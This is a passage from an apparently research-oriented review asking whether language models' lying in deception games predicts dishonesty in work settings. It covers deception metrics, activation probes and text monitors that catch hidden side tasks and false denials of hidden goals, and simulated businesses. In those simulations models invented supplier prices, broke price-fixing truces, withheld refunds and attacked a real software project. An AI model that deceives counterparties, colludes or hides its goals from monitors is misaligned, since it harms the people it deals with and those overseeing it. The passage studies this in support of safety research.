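The software compares each message with a log of what the sender has personally seen. It labels a message deceptive if the sender invents an observation, says nothing notable happened when something did, or is misleadingly vague about quantities. By this measure, 28.65% of aligned agents' messages were deceptive, compared with 21.65% of competitive agents'. This is surprising because aligned agents had no obvious reason to mislead partners who wanted the same thing.

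The size of the gap depends on whether deception is measured per message or per round. Competitive agents sent fewer than half as many messages, so they produced far fewer deceptive ones per round. The table also includes a measure calculated from the figures in Shi's thesis. This measure counts every agent-round that the researchers classed as deceptive, including those in which an agent planned to withhold something and then sent no message.

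| Group | Messages per 100 agent-rounds | Deceptive share of messages | Deceptive messages per 100 agent-rounds | Agent-rounds classed as deceptive, including planned silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 86 | 28.65% | 23.25 | 24.85% |
| Mixed | 74 | 19.31% | 14.20 | 22.35% |
| Competitive | 41 | 21.65% | 7.95 | 30.80% |

The per-message rate, in the third column, is

deceptive messages / messages that the software could check.

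It is the chance that a listener who receives a checkable message has been misled. The per-opportunity rate, in the fourth column, is

deceptive messages / agent-rounds.

Aligned agents were about 1.3 times as deceptive as competitive agents per message and 2.9 times as deceptive per opportunity, which measures how often an agent that could have spoken said something deceptive. When planned silence also counts as deception, competitive agents were the most deceptive group.

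The agent sent no deceptive message in 61% to 93% of the rounds where it had planned deception, depending on the group. For example, a competitive agent might find gold, write in its plan that it will tell nobody, and say nothing. It is debatable whether this is deception, because nobody had asked about the gold and a competitor has no clear duty to report it.

Aligned agents sent an unplanned deceptive message in 20.10% of their rounds and a planned one in only 4.75%. The labelling rule explains part of this. If an agent hears from a teammate that there is food in the Forest and passes this on, the software labels the message a fabrication, even if it is true, because the agent has never been to the Forest. Shi acknowledges this and says readers should interpret the rates accordingly. Cooperative agents have more reason to pass on news, so the rule probably inflates their rate most.

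Second-hand reports cannot explain all the invented observations, which already made up 5% to 15% of messages in the opening round, before the agents had heard anything from each other. By the last round, the share had risen to 31% to 41%. The researchers link the increase to dwindling supplies, though they note that other things also change during the game. Two of those changes would produce false labels without any intent to deceive. Later in the game, agents have more second-hand news to repeat, and they can see summaries of only the previous two rounds, so they may misremember what they saw earlier.

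The thesis also reports that deceptive messages were concentrated in private channels. That fits the idea that models are less candid when fewer players can check what they say, but it doesn't show that agents told different players different things. Testing that would require comparing each private message with what the same agent said in public or to another player. All these results come from one model run at a low reasoning setting.

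Silence raises the same problem in *Four Bridges*, the Kradle game in which message cut-offs changed some of the deception labels. Only one player has information that the others need. Each model played that role in 100 runs, and deception rates ranged from 5% for Grok 4.20 to 90% for GPT-5.5. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 2% to 11% and 83% to 94%, so chance cannot explain the gap.

An informed player in such a game can do as much damage by keeping quiet as by lying, so the measured deception rate depends heavily on whether the rubric counts silence as deception. Suppose a model deceives in 90 of 100 runs, but in 40 of those it only withholds what it knows. Counting only false statements would lower its rate from 90% to 50%.

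Kradle's rates are also per run, so they aren't directly comparable with rates per message. If one deceptive message were enough to make a run count as deceptive, a model that sent seven messages per run, each with an independent 28.65% chance of being misleading, would deceive in about 91% of runs. Shi's aligned agents and GPT-5.5 could then have very different reported rates despite behaving similarly.

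### Changing one player's goal

Models in Shi's experiment had different goals from the start. *Even More Deception* (Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues, 2026) varied one player's goal in eight-player Werewolf without changing its role. The player had its normal goal, the sole goal of surviving, or a secret goal of having its own team lose. The researchers tested four models, running 30 games for each combination of goal, role and model.

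The prompt set the goal, but the player chose whether to pursue it by lying, by keeping quiet or through its votes and night actions. The researchers measured how openly players shared their information. They did not count false statements, so the paper gives no deception rate despite its title. A Seer with its normal goal revealed its role in 36% of its utterances, compared with 20% when its only goal was to survive and 22% when its goal was to make the village lose.

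Private actions changed more. A Doctor playing for the village protected itself between 6% and 15% of the time, depending on the model, compared with between 24% and 70% when its only goal was its own survival. Protecting itself left the other villagers without its protection and didn't require anyone to lie to them.

A Seer working against the village did the most harm, cutting the village's win rate by up to 57 percentage points. The researchers read some of the most typical reasoning from these games and found Seers planning to build trust with real results and then invent evidence against innocent players. This is good evidence that the models will lie to reach a hostile goal, but selected examples can't show how often they lied.

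Fauchard and colleagues also converted the players' private reasoning and public statements into embeddings, lists of numbers that are closer together when texts have similar content. The private reasoning formed separate clusters for the different goals, while the public statements overlapped heavily. The researchers conclude that public statements reveal little about a player's goal.

The overlap doesn't mean the players were equally honest. "I checked Ana last night, and she is a werewolf" has the same embedding whether Ana is a werewolf or a villager. A Seer that switched from true reports to false ones could keep nearly the same wording, so the embeddings would barely change. Comparing each report with the Seer's night checks would reveal the lies, and the game already records both.

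The other players did no better at noticing the change. Twice a day, the researchers privately asked them whether anyone was secretly pursuing a goal that didn't match their role, and more than 90% of their answers were no.

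## Whether lying in a game predicts lying outside it

GPT-6 Astra came first in Patel's Clocktower benchmark, and one of its wins depended on sacrificing a teammate to gain the town's trust. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the same model never lied when it ran a simulated vending-machine business. Claude Opus 5.5 also deceived the town when it played evil in Clocktower, and it gave suppliers invented prices when it ran the business. Watching the two models play Clocktower would not have shown which one would lie to suppliers.

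Two models are too few to settle whether lying in games that allow it predicts lying where nobody has agreed to bluffing. But there is some evidence on each of the claims about consent, motive and skill that both sides rely on.

### What the other players have agreed to

In the 1968 essay *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?*, Albert Carr compared business with poker, where nobody thinks worse of a player for bluffing. He argued that a falsehood stops being a falsehood when everyone understands that nobody expects the truth.

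Later philosophers built similar conditions into their definitions of lying. Thomas Carson's *Lying and Deception* (2010) defines a lie as a deliberate false statement that the speaker warrants, meaning the speaker in effect guarantees its truth to the listener. Don Fallis's *What Is Lying?* (2009) holds that people lie only if they believe a norm against saying false things applies to the conversation. On either definition, a werewolf who claims to be a villager may not be lying, because everyone knows the werewolves have to make that claim too.

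This argument fits Werewolf better than Diplomacy. A villager learns almost nothing from hearing another player claim to be a villager, but a promise of support in Diplomacy is usually informative. In the 24 games against Cicero, people marked about 4% of their own messages as lies and doubted about 7% of the messages they received from other people. They evidently expected the truth most of the time, which is why lies worked. Diplomacy players accept a risk that others will lie to them, which is weaker than an understanding that nobody expects the truth.

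The players' agreement to be lied to covers alliances, plans and moves, but it probably does not cover Cicero's claim to have been on the phone with its girlfriend. That claim was about life outside the game, and the player who read it did not know that a machine had written it.

Players' consent to being deceived affects whether a lie wrongs them. To predict what a model will do outside the game, a researcher also needs to know whether the model lied because the players had consented, and cannot tell this from its messages and moves as a wolf. Its lies in that role are therefore weak evidence that it is disposed to be dishonest, but the players' consent is no reason to think it is disposed to be honest.

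A user who assigns a model the role of a wolf in the game Werewolf is asking for false statements, much like a novelist who asks a chatbot to write a swindler's dialogue. An honest assistant should be able to do both well. A model that confessed to being a wolf on the first morning would have failed at the task, and its confession would be poor evidence that it is unusually honest with customers or colleagues.

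A deceptive role explains less of a model's lying when the model can choose the role. In *LieCraft*, some models took the deceptive role far more often than others under the same rules, so much of the difference must come from the models themselves. But the setting was still openly a game, so these choices may not match what the models would do in real work.

### Skills that serve in both settings

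A convincing wolf has to keep a false story consistent, remember what each listener knows and choose when to speak. Someone running a fraud needs the same skills, so strong play is reasonable evidence that a model could deceive people outside the game. Weak play is less reliable evidence that a model can't deceive, because a better prompt might bring out the skill. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also warn that a future model might deliberately avoid deceptive play to keep researchers from studying how it deceives.

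Honest work also requires many of these skills. For example, an agent that buys goods for a company has to remember which suppliers know the company's budget and avoid revealing it to the others. A model that is good at tracking who knows what could also use that skill to cheat a client.

Companies already delegate this kind of bargaining to language models. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) gives the example of Walmart, which uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with thousands of suppliers. In the paper's experiment, a buyer and a seller exchange offers and messages about a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows how strong demand will be, and a buyer who expects strong demand has a reason to understate it.

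The experiment covered nine models and 9,840 negotiations, and talking affected who gained. When two copies of GPT-5-mini bargained, the buyer took 41.9% of the gains from trade if they could use words and 51.3% if they could exchange only numerical offers. With Google's mid-tier and flagship models, removing words helped the seller instead.

Whether any message was false can't be inferred from these shares, because a seller may gain by arguing well, by lying, or through the buyer's mistake. Mistakes were common among the weakest models, which accepted contracts that lost one side money in 19.2% of negotiations. Liang and Xu measure efficiency, how the two sides divide the gains, and how often agents accept money-losing contracts, but they don't measure honesty. A researcher could check the buyers' messages against the demand information in their prompts.

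A model's behaviour as a werewolf may be a poor guide to its behaviour as a buyer, since a model's results can change a lot even within a single bargaining problem. Google's flagship model took 67% of the gains when it bought from other companies' models, but only 48% when it sold to them. How patient the prompt made each side accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that the experiment's design could explain.

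### Signals inside the models

If a model processes lies in a game much as it processes lies elsewhere, the same tool should detect both. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso tested this with linear probes.

The researchers trained the probes on activations from Phi-4, using several sets of contrasting examples. In one set, the model received the same factual questions with an instruction to pretend to be either honest or dishonest. The researchers recorded activations at layer 20 of 40 for the last ten tokens of each example and trained the probes to distinguish the two types. They then applied the probes to Among Us game logs that had not been used in training.

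The probes were evaluated by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on a simple set of honest and dishonest prompts from earlier research reached 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception in Among Us.

AUROC alone does not give a false-alarm rate, which also depends on the threshold score for raising an alarm. Suppose the scores for honest and deceptive examples form two bell curves of equal width. A probe with an AUROC of 0.94 that caught 90% of lies would also flag about 18% of honest examples. With an AUROC of 0.99, it would flag about 2%. The paper's main text sets no threshold, so readers can't tell from it how many false alarms to expect from these probes.

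As noted earlier, a probe can succeed by detecting Impostors instead of lies, and this may also explain much of the 0.99 score. The prompt includes the player's role, and 77% of the actions in the main test involved no speech. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their methods might work for uninteresting reasons of this kind. The scores stayed above 0.95 when they tested the probes only on what a player said, without its written reasoning, so the probes did not depend on seeing a plan written out. However, the prompt still included the player's role.

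They report that transfer also works in the other direction, with probes trained on the game detecting deception in other settings. The probes did not work on TruthfulQA, however, which is a set of factual questions with correct and incorrect answers. Nobody asks the model to be dishonest in that test, so the probes may respond more to acting dishonestly than to falsehood itself.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained more powerful probes on much more varied data. *Telling FIBS* combines the game statements described earlier with 27 other families of examples, totaling 163,016 transcripts. Most come from existing datasets, with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false answer. Their largest probe, a small neural network, uses activations from six layers and all the tokens of the last exchange.

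One test used AI agents working with software tools. Some had only an ordinary task, and others also had instructions to carry out a hidden one. After each step, the researchers inserted a question asking whether the agent had done anything the user had not asked for. They then compared the probe's score for the answer "No" with its score for "Yes".

| Test | Best probe (AUROC) | Best text monitor (AUROC) |
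|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| BashArena | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The text monitors were language models that read a record of the agent's actions but not its private reasoning. The probes performed slightly better and took far less compute. False alarms were a problem in the long BashArena episodes, and to reduce them the researchers had to ask specifically about a hidden side task.

Another test, closer to the question of sincerity, used two specially trained models that both denied having the same hidden goal, though only one had it. Their transcripts looked alike, so no reader could tell from the text which denial was false. The probe had an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of false denials and wrongly flagging 3% of true ones.

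Whether a false-alarm rate of 3% is low enough depends on how common lies are. If 10 of every 1,000 denials were false, the probe would catch about nine of them but also flag about 30 honest ones, so roughly three in four alarms would be mistaken.

Models deny hidden goals outside any game, so this result shows that a detector can work on lies that no rules permit. It does not show that a detector trained only on games would do as well, because games were a small part of the training data. Hollinsworth and colleagues also cite studies finding that models may represent different forms of deception differently. The team's probes may therefore have succeeded by learning many separate signals, only one of them for game lies.

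### Why a shared signal is not a shared disposition

A probe's score depends on what happens inside a model when it says something it believes is false. A model's disposition to lie is how often it does this when it has the chance. The signal could be identical in games and outside them even if the model lies constantly in one setting and almost never in the other, so finding it in both doesn't show that a model that lies in games will also lie elsewhere.

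Two models that both lie freely as Impostors could lie at very different rates at work. Given 10,000 chances each to mislead a customer, the first might lie 10 times and the second 1,000 times. A probe that catches 94% of lies and wrongly flags 3% of honest statements would work equally well on both models, but it would flag about 309 statements from the first and 1,210 from the second.

A researcher could use these counts to estimate how often each model lies:

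lie rate = (alarm rate − false-alarm rate) / (share of lies caught − false-alarm rate).

This correctly gives 0.1% for the first model and 10% for the second. When lies are rare, however, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can greatly distort the estimate. If the false-alarm rate were 4% at work and the researcher assumed it was still 3%, the estimate for the first model would be 1.2%, about 12 times too high. A probe can therefore help measure a disposition, but only if researchers run it in both settings and check its error rate in each.

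How researchers train the probes also matters. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso used prompts telling a model to pretend to be dishonest, which is arguably what a model playing an Impostor does. If the model treats both as acting, one would expect the probes to transfer between them. The hidden-goal test is better evidence against that explanation, because its goal comes from the model's training and the transcripts do not show which model has it.

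A detectable signal also does not necessarily control what the model does. In another experiment, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso used sparse autoencoders to look for patterns in the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. The best pattern, which matched the idea that an assistant should promote honesty, separated Impostors from Crewmates with an AUROC of 0.967. They then tried to make Impostors more honest by strengthening or weakening the best patterns, but small changes made no difference and larger ones made the model hallucinate.

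### Lying in a simulated business

The emails that Li and colleagues studied come from Andon Labs' vending-machine simulation, which is closer to ordinary work than a game of Werewolf is. In *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs puts each model in charge of one machine, with $500 and a year to make money. Andon Labs tells the model in the prompt that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end. In the Arena version, models compete and may also collaborate and trade, but Andon Labs scores each one individually.

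In the Arena games of July 2026, Claude Opus 5 played against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The models knew their rivals were AIs but couldn't tell which was which because they all had human names, according to Inc. Russia. They could complain to management, which accepted reports but never acted on them.

In the first price agreement, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks below $2.15 a bottle. Once the others had agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and Opus matched the lower price the next day. Sol then asked the management to fine or disqualify Opus for breaking the agreement that Sol had broken first.

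TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, the GPT model two and Kimi one. These totals count mismatches between promises and actions, and some truces may have collapsed because a rival undercut first, as in the example above. The totals also do not show how many truces each model made. Opus 5 proposed or joined price agreements in all six games, so it may have had more to break. But Inc. Russia reports that Opus planned to break some of its promises while it was still negotiating them, which is harder to explain as a change of mind.

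Breaking agreements did not lead to first place. TechFeed reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Sol also paid customers $655 in refunds across the six games, while Opus paid $8.54.

When Andon Labs tested three newer models in September, it counted a false figure as a lie only if the true one was in the model's context window (the text available to it as it wrote) or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose. This rule excludes most memory lapses, though a model can still overlook a figure in its context window.

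Some of the examples are very unlikely to be accidents. Opus 5.5 sent a new supplier a long list of prices that it said its previous distributor had charged. Every price was between 78% and 80% of what it had paid. Random memory errors would not all have gone in the same direction by nearly the same proportion. In another run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda and told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had asked its current supplier for and failed to get. The new supplier matched the invented price.

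Carson's definition helps to separate these messages from ordinary bargaining, although Carr's writing about business could be used to defend them as bluffing. When a buyer says "I can't go above a dollar," experienced negotiators expect the claim and discount it. But a list of past prices is offered as fact, and the new supplier had no reason to treat it as a bluff. Andon Labs makes a similar distinction, considering it normal negotiation to ask for a low price and lying to invent a price history.

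### Different models in the same business

Every model in the simulation gets the same goal of making money, so the models should behave alike if the goal alone caused the lying. The table summarises reports from Andon Labs and press coverage of its tests.

| Model | Lies to suppliers | Price agreements with rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None found | Accepted some invitations |
| Claude Fable 5 | Invented a lower quote | Initiated agreements |
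| Claude Opus 5 | Invented competitors' quotes | Proposed or joined them in all six games |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Invented past prices | Rejected them about 30 times |
| GPT-5.5 | None found | Never accepted |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found | Proposed a minimum price, then undercut it |
| GPT-6 Sol | Invented a quote | None |
| Grok 4.7 | Misstated a competitor's price | None |

The differences suggest that the behaviour depends partly on the model and not only on the simulation. Findings can also go out of date quickly. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published in May, found none of the deceptive behaviour that the company had seen in earlier Claude models. Less than two weeks later, the company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that the behaviour had returned in the next model.

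Some of these comparisons rest on few runs. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to propose a cartel. Andon Labs found that the share of Fable 5's emails devoted to coordination was still more than double that of Opus 4.8.

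The table also gives little evidence that each model has one general level of honesty. Opus 5.5 repeatedly rejected collusion but lied to suppliers, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke a price agreement it had proposed but was not caught lying to suppliers. According to Inc. Russia, Opus 5 invented quotes when negotiating with suppliers in the single-player version but never lied directly to customers, although it ignored many who deserved refunds. If a model's honesty towards customers does not predict its honesty towards suppliers in the same simulation, its lies in a game of Werewolf are unlikely to predict both.

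Developers' own tests may not predict this behaviour either. According to TechFeed, Anthropic announced days before reports of the Arena results that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. The two findings can both be correct, because an audit may cover mostly conversations in which the model gains nothing by lying, while the Arena rewards the model for making money and never penalises a false quote.

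### Whether the business is still a game to the model

A simulated supplier loses nothing when a model lies to it. If the model detects that the supplier is simulated, the model's lies may be as harmless as those of a werewolf player in Werewolf, and equally poor evidence of how it would treat real people.

Some models do mention that they are in a simulation. Fable 5 considered not paying a customer because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". It also described price-fixing as unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later in that run it proposed a price agreement, noting that it could pass as market stabilisation. Fable 5 therefore did not apply a simple rule that anything goes in a simulation, though it cited the simulation when that supported what it wanted to do.

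Fable 5 also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. A model that treated the whole exercise as a game would have no obvious reason to refuse. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend more on how easily someone could detect an action than on how much harm it would do. Alternatively, safety training may include many clear examples of insurance fraud and fewer of invented supplier quotes. The published examples fit both explanations.

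Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, accepts that models behave differently in simulations. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), he suggests making simulations more realistic or testing models in the real world. He does not dismiss the simulated results, though. According to Inc. Russia, he argues that people usually know the difference between a game and real life, but nobody has shown that current models do. This is a good reason not to assume that lies will stay inside a game, but it is not evidence that they spread, because models may be able to tell the difference even though nobody has shown it.

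The results of *LieCraft* fit the idea that models respond to how serious a setting looks. But all its themes were fictional, so a model could treat even a hospital as part of a game.

A more direct test is to tell the model that the stakes are real. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, an October 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute, examines a security test in which an Anthropic model attacked a real software project. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was real did not lower the attack rate. This weakens the idea that models misbehave only because they think nobody can get hurt. But the model may not have believed the statement, and its task was to attack computer systems, so a model that behaves this way in a security test might still be honest with a supplier it believes to be real.

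Researchers could easily design a similar experiment with the vending business. They could give one group of models the usual prompt and tell another group that some suppliers are real companies, without changing the suppliers' replies. If both groups invented quotes equally often, and the second group's reasoning showed that it believed some suppliers were real, the defence that the models were only playing would be much weaker.

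### Training in one setting and testing in another

All the comparisons so far used models as their developers released them. A more direct test of whether lying can spread would be to train a model to win a game of deception, then measure its honesty in unrelated work.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) addresses part of this question. Its models bargain by text, with private information on each side. A separate judge model that sees all of this information rates how honest each bargainer is and how readily it believes the other. The researchers then use reinforcement learning to reward models for better deals.

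In several training set-ups, the models became better at bargaining and less honest, although the researchers did not directly reward lying. Training both sides together favoured the seller and left the two sides worse off in total than before training, so it did not make them more cooperative.

This shows that a reward for winning can change how honest a model is within the game, but not what happens outside it, because the honesty scores come from the same kind of bargaining that the models trained on. A model might have learned to bluff only about cars, or it might have learned that false statements help whenever someone measures its success by a single number. The second would be far more worrying in a business agent.

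Golechha and Garriga-Alonso consider it relatively safe to train models to deceive in Among Us, because such models would stay within the experiment and would be no more useful than others for paid work. They also accept that mechanisms of deception can generalise. Their safety argument depends on nobody using the models elsewhere, so it does not imply that the models would be honest if somebody did.

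As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have trained a model on a deceptive game and then measured its honesty in unrelated tasks. No study appears to have measured the same models in and out of games with comparable definitions of lying and opportunities to lie. The contrast between Astra and Opus 5.5 comes from two separate benchmarks, and neither counted lies per opportunity.

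A training study would need a control, because almost any further training can change how a model behaves. One copy of the model could train as the Impostor in Among Us, and another for equally long as a Crewmate, who wins without lying. Both would then do ordinary work, such as reporting test results or answering customers, where a false statement would sometimes help them. If only the copy trained as an Impostor became less honest, the deceptive role would be the likely cause.

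Lies in ordinary work may be rare, so the experiment would need many cases. If the control copy lied in 2% of cases and the other copy in 4%, researchers would need about 1,140 independent cases per copy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A study comparing existing models would instead need many models. With 12 models, as in *LieCraft*, the correlation between lying in games and lying elsewhere would have to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant.

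Some of this work could use existing material. Yan and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model on thousands of games of Diplomacy, so a researcher with access to it could compare its honesty before and after that training. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google start businesses that sell to real customers, and its page lists each business's website. Researchers could check what the models tell customers on those sites and in emails, and compare the results with how often the same models lied to simulated suppliers.
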